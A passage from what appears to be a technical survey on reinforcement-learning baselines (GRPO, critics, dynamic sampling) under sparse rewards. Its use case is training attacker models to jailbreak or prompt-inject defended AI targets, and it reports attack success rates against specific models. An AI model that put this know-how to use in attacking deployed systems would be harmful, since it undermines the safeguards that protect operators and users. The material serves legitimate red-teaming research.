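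| Method | Multiplier at p = 0.5 | Multiplier at p = 0.01 | Easy goal's share of the update relative to the hard goal's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, any group size | 1 | 1 | 50 to 1 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 1.86 | 2.61 | 36 to 1 |
| GRPO, G = 64 | 1.98 | 6.74 | 15 to 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 2 | 10.05 | 10 to 1 |

With eight attempts per goal, the division raises hard goals relative to moderate ones but does not distinguish among the hardest, so it does little to correct the imbalance. When p is far below 1/G, almost every mixed group contains exactly one success and so has the same σ. The multiplier then levels off near √(G − 1), or 2.65 for a group of eight. A goal with a 0.05% success rate gets practically the same multiplier as one with a 1% rate, although its successes are twenty times as rare.

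*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked 901 prompts through five GRPO training runs with groups of eight. In mixed groups, the scale factor 1/σ averaged 2.84 for prompts on which the model failed to improve, 17% higher than the 2.43 average for easy prompts. The largest possible difference is 51%, because 1/σ in a mixed group of eight always lies between 2 and 3.02.

### Arguments for and against dividing

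The main argument for the division is that hard goals need the extra weight. A developer who tests a model for many kinds of failure wants the attacker to make progress on the hard ones, but under the plain mean the easy goals dominate the update. Bay and Yearick simulated this with 6,000 prompts, groups of eight and starting success rates taken from a large set of mathematical problems. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts had a mean success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under the plain mean.

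The simulated policies were far simpler than a language model. Each prompt had its own single parameter, so progress on one prompt could not affect another. Some of the gap may also come from step size. For pass-or-fail rewards, σ never exceeds 0.5, so dividing by σ at least doubles the size of every step at a given learning rate.

*Part I* (2025), a study of common techniques in reinforcement learning for reasoning, makes the stronger claim that normalising within the group keeps the gradient signal reliable even when rewards are sparse. If reliability means the signal-to-noise ratio, this can't be right for a single group, because dividing by the group's standard deviation leaves that ratio unchanged. The division can help only by changing how much weight each group has in the total gradient.

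*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect support for favouring hard prompts. GRPO scales successes and failures symmetrically, so in a group with seven successes and one failure, the failure has an advantage of −2.65. *F-GRPO* keeps this formula but multiplies each group's advantages by a power of its failure rate, which shrinks the updates from groups that mostly succeed. With a seven-billion-parameter model and groups of eight, the share of mathematical problems solved at least once in 256 tries rose from 64.1% to 70.3%. The paper's explanation is that a group can contain several successes and still miss the rare kinds, in which case training makes the common kind more likely at the expense of the others. An attacker that keeps repeating one trick has a similar problem, but the study covered mathematics and other standard tasks, not red-teaming. *PISmith* (Yin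 and colleagues) directly raises the weight of an attacker's rare successes.

Liu and colleagues object that dividing by each group's standard deviation introduces a bias between goals, which they call a "question-level difficulty bias". If the developer wants the highest average success rate, every goal should count in proportion to ∇p, and GRPO departs from that for no reason related to this aim. The older practice of dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch does not change the balance between goals. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, adds that the largest advantages go to prompts where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, while prompts with evenly split outcomes carry the most information. That is true of single advantages but not of whole updates, as Bay and Yearick's formula shows.

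It is less clear whether the bias does harm in practice. When Liu and colleagues compared Dr. GRPO with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers. But Dr. GRPO omits both the division by σ and a separate division by response length, which weakens the penalty per token on long failures. Removing the length division explains the shorter answers, so the comparison gives little information about the division by σ. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports a test that removed only the division by σ, which improved an eight-billion-parameter model's score for expressing its uncertainty faithfully by 0.06 on average. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model on one unusual task, and it has little bearing on rewards as sparse as an attacker's.

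The objection is more serious when rewards are graded. Murphy warns that dividing by a small σ can make gradients unstable. With pass-or-fail rewards there is a limit to this, because a mixed group of eight never has a σ below 0.331. Graded rewards have no such limit. Suppose all eight attempts fail, and the judge gives seven of them a 0.02 probability of success and the eighth 0.03. The standard deviation is only 0.0033, and the advantages are

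(0.03 − 0.02125) / 0.0033 = 2.65 for the eighth attempt, and −0.38 for each of the others

These are exactly the advantages of one real success among seven failures. Under the plain group mean, they would be 0.00875 and −0.00125, a hundred times smaller than for a real success. The division removes all information about the size of the difference. *GOPO* (2026) proves more generally that in any group whose rewards differ at all, the squares of GRPO's advantages average exactly 1.

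The enlargement is useful if the eighth attempt really came closer to success, because the attacker then gets a full-sized update from a near miss. But if the judge's score merely varies by 0.01 between readings, the update is just as large and its direction is random. Against a robust target, the scores in most groups may differ only by such noise, and the few groups that contain a real success get no more weight than the rest. Many programs add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, but this dampens the noise only if the constant is about as large as the noise.

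For an attacker with pass-or-fail rewards and small groups, whether to divide by the group's standard deviation matters less than the dispute suggests. Dividing changes the balance between goals modestly and can amplify noise only up to a limit. With large groups, it shifts much more weight to hard goals. With graded rewards, a developer should first measure how much the judge's scores vary for the same response.

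### Advantages that add up to zero

Under all three formulas, the advantages in a group add up to zero. The rewards sum to G · r̄, and subtracting r̄ from each of the G rewards removes that same amount. The leave-one-out baseline and GRPO in effect also multiply the results by a constant, which leaves the sum at zero.

A lone success therefore carries as much total weight as all the failures together. In the group of eight, the success has a weight of 0.875 and the seven failures have a combined weight of −0.875. Under GRPO, these weights are 2.65 and −2.65. Half of the total weight in the attacker's update goes to making the successful text more likely, and half goes to making the seven failed texts less likely.

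The seven failures together carry as much weight as the one success, but their effect on the update depends on how similar they are. If the failed texts have little in common, their score vectors point in different directions and largely cancel. If all eight score vectors are unrelated and equal in length, the failures account for only an eighth of the update's expected squared length. If the attacker keeps producing nearly the same failed text, the score vectors add up, and the update pushes the attacker strongly away from that text.

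In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove that the advantages in a group are negatively correlated because they sum to zero, so a higher reward for one attempt lowers the advantages of all the others. They also argue that the zero-sum constraint helps confine GRPO's updates to very few directions in parameter space.

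To test this, Mishra and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with pass-or-fail rewards, using groups of 2, 4 and 8 attempts and three random seeds. Every 50 steps, they arranged the gradient contributions of a group's attempts, for selected layers, as the rows of a matrix. They then computed the matrix's effective rank, which counts the directions the rows span but gives weak directions less weight. It stayed at about 2 for all three group sizes, although the model learned faster with larger groups. They conclude that additional attempts mostly refine two existing directions and add few new ones.

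The paper's abstract attributes the low rank to the zero-sum constraint, but the body only hypothesizes that it comes from the constraint combined with the similarity of score vectors across attempts at the same problem. Advantages that sum to zero cannot produce a low rank on their own. Eight linearly independent score vectors still span eight directions after each is multiplied by its advantage, provided no advantage is zero. The update for each group is the sum of the matrix's rows, so it is a single direction whatever the matrix's rank.

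Unequal advantages lower the effective rank. For eight unrelated score vectors of equal length, the effective rank is 8 when half the attempts succeed and 3.5 when only one does, because a single row then dominates. An attacker with rare successes would therefore probably show a low effective rank even if its attempts were very varied. Mishra and colleagues did not train an attacker, so their results don't show whether larger groups would add new directions in red-teaming. But when only one attempt in a group succeeds, the attacker learns what works from that text alone.

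## When the group mean stops being informative

Against a robust target, every attempt fails in most groups, and the attacker learns nothing from those groups. The group mean can also be inaccurate because a handful of attempts gives a poor estimate of the true success rate, or because the judge has rewarded an attempt that failed. Running more attempts per group helps with the first two problems but doesn't correct the judge's mistakes, which can make training look more successful than it is.

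### Groups in which every attempt fails

The attacker samples its attempts independently, so all G attempts at a goal fail with probability (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate. The outcomes in a group are also uniform if every attempt succeeds, but this almost never happens with a weak attacker.

| Success rate | All fail, G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 | G = 256 | Attempts for an even chance of one success |
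|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% | almost 0 | 7 |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% | 8% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% | 77% | 693 |
| 0.05% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 97% | 88% | 1,386 |

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an even chance of at least one success takes about 0.69/p attempts, and a 95% chance takes about 3/p. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a 10% success rate as its example and gives a 19% chance that all eight attempts in a group fail, but that is the figure for sixteen attempts.

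For a fixed number of attempts, group size does not change the chance of seeing at least one success. Large groups seem better in the table because each one uses more queries to the target. If a developer divides N attempts at one goal into groups of G, the chance that no group contains a success is (1 − p)^G raised to the power N/G, which is (1 − p)^N for any G. With 64 attempts at a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 47%, whether the developer uses one group of 64 or eight groups of eight.

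Group size changes which failures enter the update. If one of the 64 attempts succeeds, the update uses only seven failures with groups of eight, but all 63 with a single large group. The other 56 failures contain very little information. Even with the true success rate p as the baseline, failed attempts supply only a fraction p of the average gradient, or 1% here. The larger group also gives the success more weight, especially under GRPO, but a developer could get the same effect with a higher learning rate.

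Subtracting the group mean isn't what removes the signal, since REINFORCE without a baseline learns nothing from an all-failed group either.

A group in which every attempt fails can still change the attacker if the training objective contains other terms. GRPO's usual objective penalises the attacker for moving away from its starting model, and this penalty applies to every attempt regardless of its advantage. Yin and colleagues point out that the starting model has not learned any effective attacks, so the penalty makes it harder for the attacker to learn them. When nearly all groups have uniform rewards, the penalty can make up most of the update.

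### How far the mean can be from the success rate

A developer who sees no successes in eight attempts can rule out only success rates above 31% at 95% confidence, because eight attempts would all fail 5% of the time at that rate. For a group of G attempts, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/G), or roughly 3/G. The bound is 4.6% for a group of 64 and 1.2% for a group of 256. A single success in eight attempts is hardly more precise. The group mean is 12.5%, but a goal with a true success rate of only 0.64% still produces at least one success in 5% of groups of eight.

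*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this imprecision affects the advantages. The group mean is right on average over all groups, but the attacker learns only from mixed groups, where the mean is too high on average whenever the success rate is below one half. If the rate is below 1/G, the mean of a mixed group is always too high, because at least one of its G attempts succeeded. At a true rate of 1%, mixed groups of eight have an average mean of 12.9%, so a success gets an advantage of about 0.87 instead of 0.99.

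This bias does little harm under the plain group mean. In all-failed groups the mean is too low, at 0 instead of 1%, and this offsets the error in groups with a success, so the average update is only scaled by a constant factor of (G − 1)/G. The error is larger when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because a lone success in a small group then gets the same advantage no matter how rare successes are.

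A poor estimate does more damage when the developer uses it to decide which goals to keep. Some methods make a few attempts at each goal to estimate its difficulty, then use the estimates to divide the remaining attempts among the goals. Xiong and colleagues object that a hard goal will almost certainly show no successes in the first round, so its estimated success rate is zero and it gets no more attempts. Even a goal with a 10% success rate would show no successes in eight attempts 43% of the time.

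### When the judge rewards failures

Suppose the judge recognises every real success but also passes 1% of failures. These false positives matter little when the attacker succeeds half the time, but when it succeeds in fewer than about 1% of attempts, most of the rewards go to failures.

| True success rate | Share of attempts rewarded | Share of rewarded attempts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% | 1% |
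| 10% | 10.9% | 8% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 0.05% | 1.05% | 95% |

False successes also make groups look more informative. If the true success rate is 0.1%, a perfect judge would score 0.8% of groups of eight as mixed, but this judge scores 8.5% as mixed. A developer who watches only the number of mixed groups would overestimate the training signal about tenfold.

The harm depends on whether the judge's mistakes follow a pattern. If the judge passes every failed input with the same probability f, the expected reward is p + f(1 − p), where p is the true success rate, and its gradient is (1 − f) · ∇p. The average update still points in the right direction, but updates are much noisier because eleven attempts now earn a reward for every one that truly succeeds. If all score vectors have similar lengths, the attacker needs about eleven times as many attempts to reach the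 same signal-to-noise ratio.

Real judges make more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others, so the gradient also raises the chance of fooling the judge. When 91% of rewards come from the judge's mistakes, the attacker will probably learn to cause those mistakes before it learns to beat the target. Beutel and colleagues saw something similar when their attackers pursued the easier half of a two-part reward. Larger groups don't help, because the share of false rewards stays the same.

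Missed successes are less serious. A judge that misses half of the real successes halves the effective success rate, so the attacker needs roughly twice as many attempts.

The easiest precaution is to check rewarded attempts a second time, since only about 11 in every 1,000 attempts are rewarded. If a second judge also passed 1% of failures and its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's, the share of rewarded attempts that were failures would fall from 91% to 9%. Two language models probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. A program that checks what happened avoids much of this problem. In their general tests, Yin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether a response followed the main intent of the planted instruction. They also used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for AI agents, where a program checks whether the agent carried out the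 planted action.

### Goals of unequal difficulty

The formula (1 − p)^G applies to one goal at a time. When success rates differ between goals, using the average rate for p underestimates the share of groups in which every attempt fails. If every goal had a 5% success rate, 66% of groups of eight would fail completely. If instead a tenth of the goals succeeded half the time and the rest succeeded 0.1% of the time, the average would still be about 5%, but 89% of groups would fail completely. Because (1 − p)^G is a convex function of p, differences between goals always increase the share of all-failed groups for a given average.

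Xiong and colleagues give an example from mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model trained for math, solved 26.5% of a problem set on a single try and 81.3% at least once in 256 tries. If every problem had a 26.5% success rate, the model would have solved practically all of them in 256 tries. It failed to solve nearly a fifth, so there was a group of problems with success rates close to zero, which the average doesn't show.

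They conclude that uniform groups result from taking too few samples, and that the model is usually able to solve the problem. This is reasonable for mathematics, where developers often remove problems that are far too hard before training, but an attacker's developer can't assume that every goal is achievable. Eight failures look the same whether the success rate is 1% or zero. At 0.05%, it takes almost 1,400 attempts to have an even chance of seeing at least one success, which would rule out a rate of zero.

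When some goals may be impossible, spreading a batch's attempts across more goals, in smaller groups, makes at least one success more likely. Suppose attempts succeed 2% of the time on half the goals and never on the other half. Sixty-four attempts at one randomly chosen goal have a 36% chance of producing a success, while eight attempts at each of eight randomly chosen goals have a 46% chance. The expected number of successes is the same in both cases.

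Training tends to push the success rates of different goals further apart. *Momentum for Reasoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes how uniform groups become more common as the answers to easy problems all become correct while those to hard problems all remain wrong. An attacker's average success rate can therefore look respectable after learning has nearly stopped. Groups also tend to become uniform when the attacker writes almost the same text on every attempt at a goal, because the attempts then usually all succeed or all fail.

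### The Advantage Collapse Rate

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes tracking groups with uniform rewards during training. Its metric, the Advantage Collapse Rate, is the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below a tiny threshold, typically 10⁻⁶. GRPO already calculates these standard deviations, so the metric requires no extra computation.

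One study ran 245 training configurations on mathematical problems, combining five model sizes, seven difficulty levels and seven group sizes. It compared each run's average collapse rate over the first 100 steps with its final accuracy on a standard test. The correlation was −0.785, so the early collapse rate accounted for 62% of the variance in final accuracy (R² = 0.617). The fitted line predicts that a run with an early rate of 0.6 will finish about 12 percentage points less accurate than a run with a rate of 0.2.

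In the paper's main experiments, which used groups of eight, GRPO's collapse rate ranged from 28% for a 14-billion-parameter model to 45% for a half-billion-parameter model. The paper describes these figures as shares of training batches, but by its own definition they are shares of groups. They are surprisingly high given that the training problems were ones Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved on 30% to 50% of attempts. At those success rates, at most 6% of that model's groups should be uniform when training begins. Its collapse rate averaged 40% over training, with 25% of groups all wrong and 15% all correct. The problems probably varied more in difficulty than the selection suggests, or their success rates diverged during training.

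The correlation does not show that uniform groups caused the poor results. The 245 configurations varied in model size and problem difficulty, and small models and hard problems both lead to more uniform groups and lower accuracy. When He and colleagues changed only the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the collapse rate from 0.46 to 0.08. But accuracy peaked at temperatures between 0.3 and 0.5, so having more mixed groups did not always improve it.

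An attacker's developer can use the same measure but should count all-failed groups separately from all-successful ones, since a uniform group in mathematics may mean that the model has mastered the problem. The share of uniform groups also changes little at very low success rates. With groups of eight, it falls only from 99.6% to 99.2% when the attacker's success rate doubles from 0.05% to 0.1%. The raw number of successes is more useful in that range.

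The collapse rate also needs reliable pass-or-fail rewards to be a useful measure. A judge that sometimes passes failed attempts creates mixed groups, which lowers the rate. If the judge gives graded scores, two failed attempts rarely get the same score, so the rate can be near zero even while the attacker learns only from noise. He and colleagues recommend the measure for tasks with pass-or-fail rewards and deterministic checks. They also found the problem in programming, where 41% of groups collapsed under GRPO. Their remedy, AVSPO, adds invented reward values to uniform groups so that the advantages are no longer zero.

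### Dynamic sampling

A simpler response is to discard uniform groups and sample more. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this dynamic sampling in *DAPO*. They sample 16 answers to each question, remove every group that is all correct or all wrong, and continue with new questions until the batch is full of mixed groups. They were mainly concerned about all-correct groups, which became more common as their model improved and left fewer useful questions in each batch.

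Dynamic sampling leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, because uniform groups contribute nothing to it. If a share m of groups is mixed, the average over mixed groups alone is the average over all groups divided by m. A goal whose groups are usually uniform appears less often but contributes more when it does appear, so the balance between goals is unchanged. In effect, the developer uses a larger batch and a higher learning rate. The advantage is steadier noise, because every update uses the same number of mixed groups.

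Yu and colleagues added dynamic sampling as the last of several changes to GRPO. It raised their 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. Part of this gain probably came from sampling more answers per update. They report that total training time hardly changed, because the model needed fewer steps and the longest answers determined how long each round of sampling took.

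Other groups found that the method needed more compute. In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the full DAPO method with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model over 1,000 steps. DAPO raised the average score from 37.9 to 39.8 but used 1.7 times as many GPU hours, and generating answers took nearly twice as long per step. When they replaced dynamic sampling with a small model that predicts a problem's difficulty from its text, the average score was 40.3 with about as much compute as GRPO.

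In a three-seed comparison by He and colleagues, dynamic sampling raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on one mathematics test from 65.0 to 68.3 but required 1.8 times as much sampling. Dropping uniform groups without replacing them gave 67.1 with no extra sampling. Since dropping them adds no information, the improvement probably came from larger steps or from chance. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling with groups of eight did not improve accuracy. It attributes this to the removal of correct answers from within a group, but Yu and colleagues' method removes only whole groups.

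All of these experiments used problems that the model could often solve. Yin and colleagues object that against a strong defence, where almost every group fails, dynamic sampling would discard nearly the entire batch and leave too little data for an update. A program that keeps sampling until the batch is full, as Yu and colleagues' does, avoids this shortage but needs a very large number of queries. The table uses Yu and colleagues' settings of 16 attempts per group and 512 groups per batch, and assumes the same success rate for every goal.

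| Success rate | Groups kept | Attempts per kept group | Attempts to fill one batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 20 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 15% | 108 | 55,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,008 | 516,000 |
| 0.05% | 0.8% | 2,008 | 1,030,000 |

When the success rate p is low, each kept group takes about 1/p attempts, whatever its size. At a rate of 0.1%, one update would need over thirty times the 15,000 queries that Yin and colleagues used for a whole training run. A smaller batch needs fewer queries but makes each update noisier. The objection is therefore right about the number of queries, although the discarded all-failed groups would have added nothing to GRPO's group comparison.

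Predicting difficulty doesn't solve this problem either. Zhao and colleagues keep only problems with a predicted success rate between 20% and 80%, which would exclude every goal in the table.

Xiong and colleagues instead give hard problems more attempts. One version of their method keeps sampling a problem until it finds a set number of correct answers. Another estimates each problem's success rate from earlier rounds and allocates attempts in proportion to 1/√p, with a starting assumption that keeps the estimate above zero. They report that training converged up to twice as fast as with GRPO for the same total number of samples. For an attacker, the first version needs a limit on attempts, because finding four successes at a 0.05% rate takes 8,000 attempts on average. The same number would yield 4,000 successes on a goal the attacker achieves half the time, so the method makes sense only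 if the developer values progress on the hard goal far more than progress on the easy one.

### Can GRPO handle sparse rewards on its own?

In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker to write jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. They chose GRPO over PPO partly because of sparse rewards, and describe GRPO's group comparison as "effectively addressing the issue of sparse jailbreak rewards". They also argue that a critic that predicts token by token cannot judge variety well, because variety is a property of whole texts.

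The argument about variety is sound, since attempts at the same goal are easy to compare with each other. But the claim about sparse rewards does not follow from the algorithm, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every attempt failed.

Guo and colleagues supplemented GRPO with imitation learning, training the attacker on 2,000 examples in the first of three stages. The second stage used 1,000 goals and no target. The attacker earned a reward for writing an input that matched its goal, and a bonus if that input differed from the other matching attempts in its group. Most groups in this stage would have had mixed rewards even if none of the inputs could have beaten a target.

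The target's responses affected the reward only in the third stage, which used 5,000 goals. A successful attempt received 1 plus the variety bonus, and a failed one received 0. The bonus could separate successful attempts from each other, but if every attempt in a group failed, they all still received the same reward. To keep successes from being too rare, Guo and colleagues trained the attacker against three weakened copies of the target, from the weakest to the strongest. They explain this as a response to sparse rewards, which suggests that comparing attempts within a group had not solved the problem.

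The finished attacker averaged a 65% success rate across eight target models, and a version that skipped the imitation stage averaged 56%. Imitation therefore helped but was not essential. Training for both versions used the warm-up and the weakened targets, so this comparison cannot show how GRPO would have done without them.

Yin and colleagues tested plain GRPO directly against defended targets. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, the resulting attacker averaged a 5% success rate across 13 benchmarks, compared with 87% for their modified method. They add that RL-Hammer, the earlier prompt-injection attacker, trained on an undefended model alongside the defended one to make successes less rare.

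Plain GRPO did much better against weaker targets. Yin and colleagues used it to train an attacker against each of four models on InjecAgent, a set of tests for AI agents that use tools. The attacks succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-4.1-nano and 46% against GPT-4o-mini, but only 11% against GPT-5-nano and 6% against Meta-SecAlign-8B. The algorithm was the same, so the difference came from the targets. Guo and colleagues' good results fit this pattern, because their weakened targets presumably gave the attacker enough successes to compare.

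## Critics and baselines that pool more than one group

A group mean uses only the attempts at one goal in one training step. If they all fail, the mean is zero, even if an attempt at the same goal succeeded a few steps earlier or the attacker regularly succeeds at a similar goal. Other baselines pool attempts across steps, across goals, or both. Some are simple averages, while others are critics, which can also estimate an attempt's chance of success before the attacker has finished writing it.

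### How a critic assigns credit to single tokens

In an actor-critic method, the attacker is the actor. The critic reads the goal and the part of the test input written so far, and predicts the reward the finished attempt will receive. V(t) is its prediction just before the attacker writes token t. After the attempt, the program adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between V(t) and the actual reward, and uses the same predictions to calculate the attacker's advantages.

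Advantage actor-critic (A2C) works this way and normally makes one update from each fresh batch. PPO adds a clipping rule so it can reuse a batch for several updates. GRPO keeps the clipping and drops the critic.

The simplest advantage for token t is r − V(t). The prediction depends on the goal and on earlier tokens but not on token t, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, just as with a fixed baseline. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) also uses the way the predictions change as the text grows. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, set out the steps for a reward that arrives only at the end. For each token except the last, the program calculates how much the prediction rose or fell:

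δ(t) = V(t + 1) − V(t)

For the last token, T, the actual reward replaces the next prediction, so δ(T) = r − V(T). The advantage of a token is its own change plus a discounted sum of the later ones:

A(t) = δ(t) + λ · δ(t + 1) + λ² · δ(t + 2) + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the sum is again r − V(t). At λ = 0, each token gets credit only for the change in the prediction immediately after it.

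Suppose an attempt has three tokens, and the critic has learned that the second one makes success much more likely. Before each token, it predicts 0.01, 0.01 and 0.30 respectively. The table gives the advantages for an attempt that succeeds and for one that has the same first two tokens but fails.

| Outcome and λ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, λ = 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
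| Success, λ = 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Success, λ = 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Failure, λ = 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.30 |
| Failure, λ = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.30 |
| Failure, λ = 0 | 0 | 0.29 | −0.30 |

With λ = 0, the second token gets an advantage of 0.29 whether or not the attempt succeeds, and the third gets the negative advantage for the failure. A group baseline can't separate the tokens this way, because it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. But if the critic was wrong to raise its prediction to 0.30, the attacker learns to write a useless token. With λ below 1, the critic's errors bias the average update, and running more attempts at the same step does not remove that bias.

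### A critic when nearly every attempt fails

At a success rate of 1%, a critic that predicts 0.01 for every attempt has a mean squared error of 0.0099, while one that always predicts zero has an error of 0.0100. Learning even the average success rate therefore barely reduces the error, and the critic soon predicts almost zero for every text. Its error is very low on a scale from 0 to 1, but that doesn't show that the critic is useful. Qi and colleagues instead track explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that the predictions account for. It is zero for a critic that makes the same prediction for every text.

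When the critic's predictions are all close to zero, so are the changes between them, and GAE computes the advantages almost entirely from the final reward. In a successful attempt, the advantage of token t is then about λ^(T − t). The credit depends only on the token's distance from the end of the text, even though the critic appears to assign it token by token. With λ = 1, every token gets the raw reward. With λ = 0.99 and a 200-token text, the last token gets nearly full credit and the first gets 13% of it. With λ = 0.95, the first token gets less than a ten-thousandth.

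One common fix sets λ = 1 − 1/(αL), where L is the length of the text and α is a constant that the developer chooses. The first token of a long text then receives about e^(−1/α) of the final reward, however long the text is. This share is 8% for α = 0.4, which Qi and colleagues found best in their tests, and 51% for α = 1.5. For an attacker whose critic has trained on few successes, a large α or λ = 1 is safer.

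An untrained critic can be worse than no critic. If it starts by predicting 0.3 for everything, every failure has an advantage of −0.3, and at a 1% success rate the update has over nine times the second moment it would have with the true mean as the baseline. Qi and colleagues pass the critic's output through an arctangent to keep predictions within the range of possible rewards. This made training more stable, but an output of zero then corresponds to a prediction of 0.5, a poor starting point when 99 attempts in 100 fail. In their larger experiments, they trained only the critic for the first 15 iterations. Developers training an attacker have good reason to do the same.

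A critic can learn to predict zero from failures alone, but to learn which openings lead to success, it needs several successes that begin in similar ways and failures that begin differently. The attacker has to find those successes first, without the critic's help. After that, the attacker changes with every update and the critic has to catch up. With λ = 1, this delay has little effect. If the success rate rises to 20% while the critic still predicts 1%, the attacker needs about 23% more attempts than it would with an accurate baseline. With a smaller λ, the outdated predictions also distort credit assignment.

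Several research teams have run into this delay. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on one attempt per task and attributes most of the instability to the policy and critic depending on each other. One of its remedies is to train the critic on many earlier attempts before reinforcement learning begins. *Li2SAO* (2026) reproduced the method without that pretraining and fell well behind GRPO in the early steps. It then used group-relative advantages until the critic had learned enough to switch to GAE. An attacker facing a robust target would gain less from this, because nearly all of its early groups have uniform rewards. Pretraining the critic requires earlier attempts that include successes, which the developer lacks.

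*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts with highly variable rewards can dominate the critic's updates. A pass-or-fail reward has a variance of 0.25 when half the attempts succeed and about 0.01 when one in a hundred does, so the critic's errors on moderately difficult goals can keep it from learning about hard ones. *EasyPPO* divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its sampled rewards. That standard deviation is zero when every attempt at a goal fails, so an attacker's program would have to set a minimum value for it.

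### What a critic can still add

A critic's parameters persist from one step to the next, so it can retain some information about a success that occurs only once in 200 steps, while a group mean uses only the current group's rewards. Because the critic takes the goal as input, it can also apply what it learned on one goal to another, including a goal the attacker has never attempted.

When successes are rare, even a perfectly accurate baseline removes very little noise if it is fixed before the attempt begins. A critic that updates its prediction during the attempt can remove more. If the fortieth token ensures that a text succeeds, an accurate critic's prediction rises almost to 1 at that point, so the remaining tokens get advantages near zero and add almost no noise to the update. With λ below 1, the tokens before the fortieth also lose most of their undeserved credit.

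The critic may even let the attacker learn from groups in which every attempt fails. Suppose an opening has worked on easy goals, and the critic predicts that it will also help on a hard one. With λ below 1, a failed attempt at the hard goal can then still make the opening more likely. No group baseline could provide this information, but it is only useful if the critic's prediction is right. Otherwise, the attacker is learning to produce openings that the critic overrates, much as it can learn to exploit a judge's errors.

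The developer can also give the critic information the attacker lacks, because the critic is needed only during training. Qi and colleagues gave it the reference answer to each mathematical problem, which sped up learning. An attacker's critic could receive the judge's rubric for the goal. It should not receive the target's response, because the response depends on the tokens whose advantage the critic helps to calculate, so using it would change the average update. Even the rubric may not help much. On a task with rubric-based rewards, giving the critic the rubric made its predictions more accurate but did not improve the trained model.

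### Averages that need no critic

The cheapest way to pool attempts is a running average b, which moves a small step towards each new reward:

b ← b + η · (r − b)

Here η sets how quickly the average forgets. It costs almost nothing, but a single number suits only goals that are about equally hard.

A mean over the whole batch has the same weakness but needs no history. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the batch mean from every reward and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. This works with a single attempt per goal, so a batch can cover many goals. Before this normalisation, the method deducts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In a batch with no successes, only this penalty varies between attempts, and dividing by the standard deviation makes its variation as large as that of the rewards in a batch with successes. A developer who uses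 this method on a robust target should remove the penalty or keep it out of the normalised reward.

For harder tasks, Hu and colleagues recommend a second version, which subtracts the group mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This adapts to each goal's difficulty without rescaling each group separately, as GRPO does, but groups whose rewards are all equal again contribute nothing.

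*Single-stream Policy Optimization* makes one attempt at a goal at a time and keeps a separate estimate of each goal's success rate. It stores a count of successes S and a count of failures F for each goal, and uses S/(S + F) as the baseline. After each attempt, it multiplies both counts by a factor ρ and adds the new result. The factor ranges from 0.875 to 0.96 and is smaller when the policy has changed more, so the estimate reflects roughly the last 8 to 25 attempts at the goal.

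A memory this short cannot measure a 1% success rate. Suppose ρ is 0.875 and the first eight attempts at a goal all fail, which sets the estimate to zero. The next success raises the estimate to 12.5%, and each failure after that lowers it by an eighth of its value. One success in a group of eight also gives an estimate of 12.5%.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* presents this design as a way to stop wasting attempts on uniform groups. This works for goals with a mixed history, but a goal that has never succeeded has an estimate of exactly zero, so its next failure has zero advantage before batch-wide normalisation. The method also chooses goals in proportion to √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05, where v is the stored estimate, so it picks a goal with v = 0.5 eleven times as often as one that has never succeeded. That saves effort in mathematics, but a red-teamer may care most about the goals it rarely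 picks. For sparse rewards, the paper suggests making several attempts at each prompt in a batch, with the stored estimate as their shared baseline.

Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SPO++*, improve the method's normalisation and record-keeping, but acknowledge that it still needs recurring tasks, initial estimates made before training, and a way to get through the early period when there are no successes. A developer who generates new goals throughout training would have no stored estimates for them, but a critic could at least guess from each goal's wording.

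### One batch under each baseline

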